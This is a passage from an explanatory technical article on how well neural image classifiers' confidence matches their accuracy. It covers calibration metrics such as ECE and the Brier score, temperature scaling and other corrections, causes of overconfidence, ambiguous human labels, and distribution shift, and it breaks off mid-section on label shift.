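# Confidence calibration of neural image classifiers and how explanation methods affect it

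## What does it mean for an image classifier's confidence to be calibrated?

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as benign and malignant, or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Besides a class, a network outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the chance that the class is right. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, if a classifier gives many pictures a confidence of 0.8 and about 80% of them belong to the predicted class, its confidence is calibrated at that level.

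The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often it rained in each group. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. For neural networks, the standard reference is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), which also explains why people need to be able to trust a network's stated confidence. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure of an obstacle, and an automated diagnosis should go to a doctor when its confidence is low.

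### From one image to a confidence

Take a network with three classes, cat, dog and fox, and give it one photograph. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here that gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.66. With $K$ classes, the confidence cannot fall below $1/K$.

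Nothing in this arithmetic ties 0.66 to a frequency in the world. Double all three logits and the prediction is still cat, but the confidence rises to 0.86. Whether the network is right depends only on which logit is largest, while its confidence depends on how far apart the logits lie, so a network can be good at one and poor at the other. (Temperature scaling, a common correction, uses this freedom: it divides all logits by one fitted number.)

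Guo and colleagues state the requirement as follows. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A classifier is calibrated if it is right on a fraction $p$ of the images to which it assigns confidence $p$. This is a property of a group of predictions, so it can only be checked on many images with similar confidence, not on a single image. A prediction of "cat" with confidence 0.66 can turn out right or wrong without contradicting that confidence, just as a dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain.

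Even a calibrated network can give confidences that are wrong for individual images. Suppose that half the images at confidence 0.8 are sharp and the network gets 95% of them right, while the other half are blurred and it gets 65% right. It is right on 80% of the images overall, so it is calibrated at 0.8, but that confidence is too low for every sharp image and too high for every blurred one. *Beyond calibration* (2022) treats this mismatch as a separate quantity from calibration error, called the grouping loss, which no calibration measure detects.

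### Weaker and stronger definitions

The condition above, called top-label calibration or confidence calibration, looks only at the winning class. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes it as the weakest notion of calibration in the literature. This weakness matters when the probabilities of the other classes are important. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else from a long list. Top-label calibration applies only to the 50%, so it gives no assurance that the 10% is reliable.

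Classwise calibration covers each class separately. Among all images to which the network gives a dog probability of 0.1, one in ten should be a dog, whether or not "dog" was the top prediction. Full-distribution calibration, which some papers call canonical calibration, applies to the whole vector of class probabilities. Among all images that get (0.66, 0.24, 0.10), 66% should belong to the first class, 24% to the second, and 10% to the third.

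*Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a three-class example of how these demands differ. A classifier outputs six probability vectors, one for each ordering of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If all six are equally common, the classifier's top prediction is right 60% of the time, as stated, and each class taken alone also occurs at the stated rate. These rates match because errors on one vector offset errors on another. When the classifier outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), for example, the three classes actually occur 0%, 70% and 30% of the time.

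Full-distribution calibration implies both weaker forms, but calibration for every class does not imply calibration for the top label. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of 40 predictions that is calibrated for every class, yet the 20 predictions with confidence 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. Terminology also varies. Gupta and Ramdas, in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), reserve "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition, under which confidence must match accuracy for each predicted class. If a network makes equal numbers of cat and dog predictions with confidence 0.8, and is right on 90% of the cat predictions and 70% of the dog predictions, it passes the usual test but fails theirs. Below, top-label calibration has the ordinary meaning, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$.

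Researchers settle for the weak version mostly because the strong one is impractical with many classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a perfectly calibrated full distribution from a badly calibrated one takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of classes, and Gupta and Ramdas put the practical limit at four or five classes. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, has a thousand. The calibration figures in papers on image classifiers are therefore usually top-label figures.

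### Measuring the gap

Confidence is continuous, so two images rarely have exactly the same value. The usual solution is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The example below groups 100 images into three bins.

| Mean confidence | Images | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
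| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the points at 0.95 and 0.75 lie a little below it, which means overconfidence, and the point at 0.55 lies on it. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. The plain diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

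The expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the table, this gives 0.025 + 0.015 + 0 = 0.04, so confidence and accuracy differ by four percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues also use the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.05 here. ECE with 15 equal-width bins has become the default, and much of what researchers believe about calibration is based on it.

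### What ECE misses

The table is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences would typically have a higher ECE on 100 images than the 0.04 in the example. In the bottom bin, it would get 11 of 20 images right on average, but it would often get 9 or 13 by chance, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. Across all three bins, these chance deviations give an expected ECE of about 0.05.

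Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect with realistic confidences in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose scores followed the distribution of a real network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Across repeated samples of 200 images, ECE was systematically well above zero. In another simulation, detecting a miscalibration of 2% reliably took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, the miscalibration had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. Many medical test sets are that small. The bias also distorts the choice of correction method. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same method as choosing by the paper's best estimate of the true error for only three of ten networks. Using a version of ECE with equally filled bins, whose number adapts to the data, raised this to seven.

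Binning can also make the measured error too low, because errors inside one bin can cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a simple example: a bin holds equal numbers of scores of 0.35 and 0.65, and the true frequency is 0.5 for both. The average score and the average outcome are both 0.5, so ECE is zero, although every score is off by 0.15. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured error, and that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also show the problem in a real network, which had 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. After they recalibrated it, its measured calibration error on 25,000 images was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

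Using few bins can therefore underestimate calibration error, while using many bins on little data can overestimate it, and the right number depends on the sample. The choice also affects comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that whether more accurate networks appear better or worse calibrated can depend on the bin size.

Newer estimators don't use bins. Calibration error is the most that recalibrating a model's outputs could reduce its loss, so *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a recalibration function on part of the labelled data and measures how much it lowers the loss on the rest. An imperfect function achieves only part of the possible reduction, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error. On test problems where the true error was known, the method was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for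 two classes and the best of 5 for more than two. Most published results still use binned ECE, and small differences in ECE between two methods are suspect, especially on small test sets.

Another flaw lies in the concept of calibration itself, so a better estimator cannot fix it. Kumar and colleagues describe a collection of images, half dogs and half cats, and a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every one of them. The classifier is perfectly calibrated but useless. In general, a model that ignores the image and always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of each class, has no calibration error. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise criticizes ECE because a model can lower it without becoming more useful.

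### Scores that a useless classifier cannot win

Scoring rules compare each prediction with the true class and can reward probabilities for being informative as well as calibrated. The most common rules that do this are the Brier score and the log loss. The Brier score sums the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its outcome $y_k$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class.

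$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k}(p_k - y_k)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log loss} = -\log p_{\text{true}}$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. For the photograph with probabilities (0.66, 0.24, 0.10), the Brier score is about 0.18 and the log loss 0.42 if the animal is a cat. If it is a dog, they are about 1.02 and 1.43. The Brier score in this form runs from 0 to 2. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single image whose true class got probability zero makes it infinite. Most networks minimise log loss in training, where it is called cross-entropy.

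Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, as the dog-and-cat classifier shows. Unlike ECE, neither score needs bins.

What a proper score gives up is a clean reading, since it mixes calibration with other things. But the mixture comes apart. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes the split for a yes-or-no outcome. Group the predictions by the probability they state. Let group $g$ hold a fraction $w_g$ of all predictions, let $s_g$ be the probability stated in it, and let $r_g$ be the share of its predictions that turn out true. Then

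$$\text{Brier} = \sum_g w_g\,(s_g - r_g)^2 \;+\; \sum_g w_g\,r_g\,(1 - r_g).$$

The left-hand term is calibration error. The right-hand term, called refinement, shrinks as the groups become purer, with $r_g$ closer to 0 or 1. If the outcome is whether the prediction was right, and each of the 100 images is assigned its bin's mean confidence, calibration error is 0.0020 and refinement is 0.1575, for a Brier score of 0.1595. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 0.77, reduces calibration error and ECE to zero but raises the Brier score to 0.1771, so the perfectly calibrated constant scores worse than the slightly miscalibrated confidences.

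Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, uses the form of the split that forecasters prefer:

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the score from always predicting the base rate, so it doesn't depend on the model. Discrimination is how much the model improves on that score by telling cases apart. In the example, the sum is 0.0020 − 0.0196 + 0.1771. Log loss splits into the same three terms, but with a different measure of distance between probabilities.

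According to *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), adjusting a model's outputs after training can reduce only the miscalibration term. Recovering information that the model loses between the image and the score requires changing the model, and reducing the uncertainty that remains given the image itself requires richer or better data. The decomposition also shows that the Brier score measures more than calibration, so a network can lower its score by becoming more accurate while its calibration gets worse. The Brier score is still commonly described as a calibration measure. For example, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) offers it as a bin-free alternative to ECE and calls it a measure of total calibration.

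### Accuracy and failure detection are separate matters

Resin shows that recalibration can reduce a classifier's calibration error while making its predictions much less accurate. He reexamined the method that had performed best on a version of ECE in Gupta and Ramdas's comparison. It replaces each class probability with the observed frequency in its bin, without the usual rescaling to make the results sum to one. Averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the classwise miscalibration term fell from 0.039 to 0.003 (in units of a hundredth), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. Another method in the same study fits a smoothed monotone curve to each class and then rescales the results. It reduced miscalibration only to 0.033 but left accuracy at 77.3%.

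Failure detection is easy to confuse with calibration because both concern confidence. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) defines failure detection as distinguishing wrong predictions from right ones by how their confidences rank. Failure detection therefore requires only that wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones, whatever the actual values are.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, give a toy example of two models that differ in calibration but rank their predictions equally well. Both models give the same label to every image, and each image's chance $q$ of being labelled correctly is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Model 1 reports $q$ as its confidence. Model 2 reports $0.9 + 0.1q$, so its confidence never falls below 0.9, even on images it almost always gets wrong. Over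 10,000 simulated predictions, the ECE was 0.02 for Model 1 and 0.45 for Model 2. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.82 for both models, because squeezing the confidences into a narrow band does not change their order. They add that temperature scaling likewise does not affect failure detection, but this is strictly true only for two classes. With more classes, the confidence depends on all the logits, so temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence.

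A model that always reports the base rate has no calibration error but cannot rank anything. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, conclude that calibration and good ranking are independent requirements and ask which one a given use needs. A hospital that wants to send the least certain 20% of scans to a radiologist needs only a good ranking, since it can find the cut-off on a validation set. Calibration becomes necessary when a decision depends on the value of the probability. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 0.8, and that rule works only if cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be positive 80% of the time.

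Large comparisons suggest that better calibration does not reliably improve error detection in practice. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including scores from methods with a record of better calibration, and none consistently beat plain softmax confidence at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues also found that plain softmax confidence performed best overall. Improvements in calibration and error detection therefore have to be shown separately.

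### Calibrated on which images?

Calibration is defined relative to a particular distribution of images and labels, so a classifier can be calibrated on one source of data but not on another. In-distribution images come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution images come from a different one. A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is later applied to.

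*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists changes of weather, lighting and sensor as everyday causes of distribution shift. In the medical datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues study, the causes include a new scanner, a different staining protocol for tissue slides, another patient population, or a change in how common the disease is. The old classes still apply in all of these cases, and Jaeger and colleagues distinguish them from new-class shifts, in which the image belongs to no class the network knows. In their example, a classifier for apes and bears can still be right about an ape of an unfamiliar breed, but any prediction it makes for a meerkat is wrong. The only calibrated confidence for the meerkat would be zero, which a softmax over two classes cannot produce because the larger of its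 two probabilities is always at least 0.5.

### Where explanations touch confidence

Explanation methods are meant to show why a network made its prediction, and they relate to confidence in three ways. First, many of them cover or blur part of an image, record how the network's output changes, and draw a saliency map of the regions that mattered. The altered images are a kind of distribution shift, so the explanation depends on confidences whose calibration is in doubt. Second, explanations can serve as a training signal, for instance by penalising a network for relying on the background, and such training may change the network's confidence as well as the image regions it relies on. Third, a concept bottleneck model predicts human-readable attributes such as "yellow wing" and then predicts the label from those attributes alone. It therefore has one set of probabilities for the concepts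 and another for the label, and good calibration in one does not guarantee good calibration in the other.

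## Why are trained networks miscalibrated, and how is that corrected?

Training a network to lower the cross-entropy loss shapes both its class predictions and its confidence in them. Because this loss is strictly proper, a flexible enough network trained on unlimited data would end up calibrated. In practice, training reuses a limited set of images many times. The network soon classifies almost all of them correctly, and after that it can lower the loss mainly by becoming more confident.

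### How training inflates confidence

A network might give a training photograph of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. It predicts the correct class with a confidence of 0.87, so the loss is −log 0.87, or 0.14. Training can still reduce the loss without changing the predicted class. If the weights grow until the logits are 8, 4 and 0, the confidence rises to 0.98 and the loss drops to 0.02.

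The gaps between the winning logit and the others are called margins. If $\Delta_j$ is the margin over class $j$, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

Confidence rises as any margin grows but never reaches 1, so the loss never reaches zero and training has no natural stopping point. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that margins can keep growing after the network classifies all its training images correctly.

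This growing confidence is justified on the training images, because the network classifies them all correctly. But a network that is right on 75% of new images still produces large margins on them, including on many it gets wrong. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) followed small networks through training on CIFAR-10. Their calibration error on the training images fell towards zero, but on test images it did not reliably fall and sometimes rose. The gap between training and test calibration error was widest with Muon, a recent training algorithm that produces unusually large margins.

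A network's accuracy can improve while its predicted probabilities get worse. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and reduced the step size after 250 passes through the data. During the rest of training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the log loss on the same test images rose. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the log loss of an 18-layer network into calibration error and refinement, and found that the two reach their lowest points at different times. The common practice of keeping the version of the network with the lowest validation loss is therefore a compromise that is best for neither. They suggest choosing the version with the best refinement and correcting its calibration afterwards.

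Miscalibration has causes besides memorising the training images. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. The choice of loss also affects calibration. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that training with cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as training with squared error, and Morosini and colleagues found that their networks became underconfident with squared error.

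### The 2017 finding

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues later showed that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016, both trained on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, and its ECE was 4.9%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%.

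Guo and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time. Making a ResNet deeper, or giving each layer more filters, lowered its error but raised its ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. This fits the account above, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller margins. They said they could not claim causality.

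### Newer networks can be underconfident

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families to see whether more accurate networks are worse calibrated, as many people had concluded from the 2017 results. Vision transformers were among the best calibrated. They cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. Larger models within a family still tended to be slightly worse calibrated, but the differences between families were bigger. The amount of pretraining data hardly mattered. One ResNet had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major factor in calibration.

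Later evidence suggests that architecture is less decisive. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested newer pretrained networks on ImageNet and found them underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. When such networks were adapted to four medical image collections, the convolutional ones were better calibrated than the transformers on all four. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a ResNet and a vision transformer on images of digestive diseases and found no detectable difference in calibration.

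Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. One possible cause is label smoothing, a training technique explained below that makes a network's predictions less confident. In the 2021 study, the only family trained with label smoothing was also the only one that was strongly underconfident. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) also found that all its label-smoothed networks were underconfident on validation images.

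CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images paired with text, can classify images without any training on the classes in question. It turns the image and each class name into vectors, measures their similarity, divides each similarity by 0.01 and applies softmax (*Bridging the Confidence Gap*, 2026). Similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 become logits of 30 and 28, which give two classes probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Without the division, the probabilities would be 0.505 and 0.495. This difference probably explains why reports on CLIP's calibration disagree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) calls vision-language models underconfident because their raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities, whereas Minderer and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet and found it well calibrated for its accuracy.

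The built-in divisor does not suit every dataset. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that roughly doubling CLIP's logits improved its calibration on CIFAR images, so CLIP had been underconfident there. Adapting the model can make it overconfident instead. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) examined a method that tunes CLIP's text prompt separately for each test image. Across four variants of ImageNet, the method raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 59.8%, but it also raised ECE from 5.0% to 12.1%.

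Neither a network's age nor its architecture reliably indicates whether its confidence is too high or too low. Measuring this requires labelled images, which can then also be used to correct the confidence.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For the logits 4, 2 and 0, this gives:

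| $T$ | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Setting $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising $T$ to 2 lowers the top confidence from 0.87 to 0.67, and a temperature below 1 raises it. As $T$ grows without limit, all $K$ probabilities approach $1/K$. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest.

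To choose $T$, one freezes the network, runs it on $n$ labelled images that it did not train on, and finds the temperature with the lowest log loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{i,j}/T}}$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is the logit of image $i$ for class $j$, and $y_i$ is the true class. The images must not come from the training set. Networks often classify all their training images correctly, and in that case the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so fitting $T$ would make the network even more confident.

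Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit that the scaled probabilities predict. Suppose every validation image has the logits 4, 2 and 0 in some order, and the true class has the highest logit in 67% of images, the middle one in 24% and the lowest in 9%. The true class then has an average logit of 3.16. The scaled probabilities give an average of 3.70 at $T = 1$, which is too high, and 3.15 at $T = 2$, so the fitted temperature is almost exactly 2. The problem is convex in $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global one, and Guo and colleagues solved it in about ten iterations.

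In their experiments, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. It also works on underconfident networks. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

How well temperature scaling works depends on the images used to fit the temperature. In the brain tumour study, the fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68. They reduced ECE in eight of nine runs, and for one large vision transformer it fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. But the networks were right on 98–99% of the validation images and did worse on the test images, so the temperatures made them overconfident.

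### Corrections with more freedom

A single temperature raises or lowers confidence in every prediction together, so it cannot correct both errors in a network that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about dogs. More flexible methods can, but they have more parameters to fit from the same labelled images.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the corrected probability never decreases as the predicted probability rises. With two classes, it sorts the validation images by predicted probability and fits a non-decreasing step function to the observed outcomes. If 70% of the images with a predicted probability of 0.9 are positive, the function maps 0.9 to about 0.7. With more classes, the usual approach fits one function per class and rescales the results to sum to one, which can change the predicted class. Each step needs enough images to give a stable frequency.

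Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the probability of each class depend on those of all the others. It takes the logarithms of the network's probabilities $p$, multiplies them by a fitted matrix $W$, adds a fitted vector $b$ and applies softmax again:

$$q = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

If a network often mistakes foxes for dogs, an entry in $W$ can shift probability from dog to fox. Matrix scaling does the same with logits in place of log probabilities, and vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. The number of fitted values grows quickly with the number of classes:

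| Method | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Guo and colleagues fitted the correction methods on 5,000 CIFAR-100 validation images. Matrix scaling overfitted these images and raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 5.0%, and vector scaling lowered it to 1.3%, about the same as a single temperature did.

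That ranking varies between datasets. On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues found that a version of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy beat temperature scaling on every network they tried. On their medical datasets, one of which has only 780 images in total, temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods. Penalties on the fitted parameters can also make the larger calibration models usable. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) penalise the offsets, the diagonal and the rest of the matrix separately, and report substantial gains over existing methods of this type. For someone with a few hundred labelled images, a single temperature remains the safer choice.

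### Changing the training instead

Other methods limit confidence during training. Label smoothing does this by changing the target probability for the true class, which is 1 in ordinary training. With $K$ classes and smoothing of strength $\varepsilon$, the target is $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ for the true class and $\varepsilon/K$ for each of the others. For ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and it increases if the gap grows further.

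Entropy regularisation keeps the training target unchanged and subtracts a multiple $\beta$ of the prediction's entropy from the loss. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, so subtracting it favours less confident predictions. Near certainty, lowering the confidence slightly increases the entropy term by more than it increases the log loss, so the loss is always lowest at a confidence below 1. With two classes and $\beta = 0.5$, that confidence is about 0.90.

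Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues designed for object detection in 2017, multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the probability $p$ of the true class rises:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 2$, an image at $p = 0.5$ keeps a quarter of its usual loss, and an image at $p = 0.9$ keeps only a hundredth. Images the network already classifies well therefore have little effect on the logits during training. However, focal loss is not a proper score. If images of a certain kind belong to the first of two classes 80% of the time, the loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of about 0.63. A large $\gamma$ can therefore turn overconfidence into underconfidence.

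Ensembling trains several networks and averages their probabilities. Suppose three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, with "dog" as the only alternative. The third network predicts "dog" with confidence 0.75, so the three confidences average 0.87, but the ensemble's confidence in "cat" is 0.70. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, and its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Ensembling therefore helps calibration if the members are overconfident. If they are already calibrated, the ensemble will tend to be underconfident and need a temperature below 1.

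It is less clear whether such training beats ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing. The smoothed networks were better calibrated before temperature scaling, but the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated afterward. They concluded that smoothing merely lowers confidence, as a temperature does, but without fitting the size of the reduction to data. *Rethinking Early Stopping* cites a similar 2021 result by Wang and colleagues, in which changes to the loss improved calibration before post-hoc correction but not after it.

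More recently, Morosini and colleagues designed a loss that penalises predictions that change easily when the image is slightly altered. It reduced test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9% in networks trained with Muon, and from 8.1% to 5.6% in networks trained with standard stochastic gradient descent. They compared it with plain cross-entropy without temperature scaling, so fitting a single temperature might have achieved some or all of the same gain.

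### When people disagree about the label

All of these corrections assume that each validation image has one correct label, but some images are ambiguous. Suppose 60% of people see a cat in a certain kind of blurred photograph and 40% see a dog. Datasets usually store only the majority vote, so every such photograph is labelled "cat". A network that always answers "cat" then matches every label, and fitting the correction pushes its confidence towards 1, although only 60% of people would agree with it.

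Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured the effect with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. He trained ResNets of three sizes and fitted two temperatures for each, one to single labels and one to the full spread of human labels. He then scored both against the human spread on images not used in either fit. The temperature fitted to human labels was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high and gave a better Brier score for every network, but only by 0.002 to 0.003. Isotonic regression left gaps of the same size. On a language task with much more disagreement, the average gap was 0.079. Dogah also reports that the gap grows with network size, but the three image values, all between 0.002 and 0.003, are too little evidence to establish a trend for images.

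Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, used the same photographs and found what looks like a much larger effect. They computed ECE by drawing a random human label for each image instead of the majority label:

| ECE against human labels | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.97% | 4.99% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 4.29% | 4.48% |
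| Temperature fitted to human labels | 1.51% | 0.85% |

Ordinary temperature scaling removed only a small part of the error. It set the ResNet's temperature to 2.03, but matching the human labels required 3.18. The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because the Brier score squares each error. An excess confidence of 0.04 adds only about 0.002 to the score, and in Tao and colleagues' data the ResNet's Brier score improved only from 0.112 to 0.110. Someone who reads the confidence as a probability would still notice an excess of four percentage points.

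A more flexible correction does not help if it is fitted to the same majority labels. Dirichlet calibration fitted to them left the ResNet with an ECE of 4.46%, slightly worse than a single temperature. Replacing the majority label with one randomly chosen human answer per validation image was enough to bring the ECE down to about 1.5%, because the disagreement between people still shows up across the whole set. Many datasets collect several answers per image and keep only the most common one, so keeping the rest would take little extra work.

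Tao and colleagues also tested skin lesion images, where a vision transformer still had an ECE of 17% after temperature scaling. This medical evidence is weaker because they had to simulate the dermatologists' votes from how often diagnoses are typically confused.

When a network calibrated in the usual way gives an ambiguous image a confidence of 0.98, it means that the majority of people would very probably choose that label, not that 98% of them would. If a test can establish the correct label, the network should be calibrated against the test result instead of the majority opinion or the spread of votes. For example, a clinic that wants the probability that a lesion is malignant has to calibrate against biopsy results.

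## Why does calibration fail when the images in use differ from the training images?

A network computes its confidence from the image alone, so on images from a new source, its accuracy can fall more than its confidence does. How this happens, and whether it can be corrected without new labels, depends on what has changed: the images, the class frequencies, or the relation between image and label.

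### Kinds of shift

Let $p(x)$ describe how common each image $x$ is, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the chance that image $x$ has label $y$. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A typical cause is a new scanner that takes noisier chest X-rays. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) adds that a corrupted image fits this definition only if its label can still be recovered. A satellite photograph taken through complete cloud cover doesn't fit, because it no longer shows what lies below.

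Label shift changes how common each class is, while the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose a network learned to detect a disease in a hospital where half the patients had it, and a screening clinic where only 10% have it starts using the network. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities, up to a constant that makes them sum to one:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

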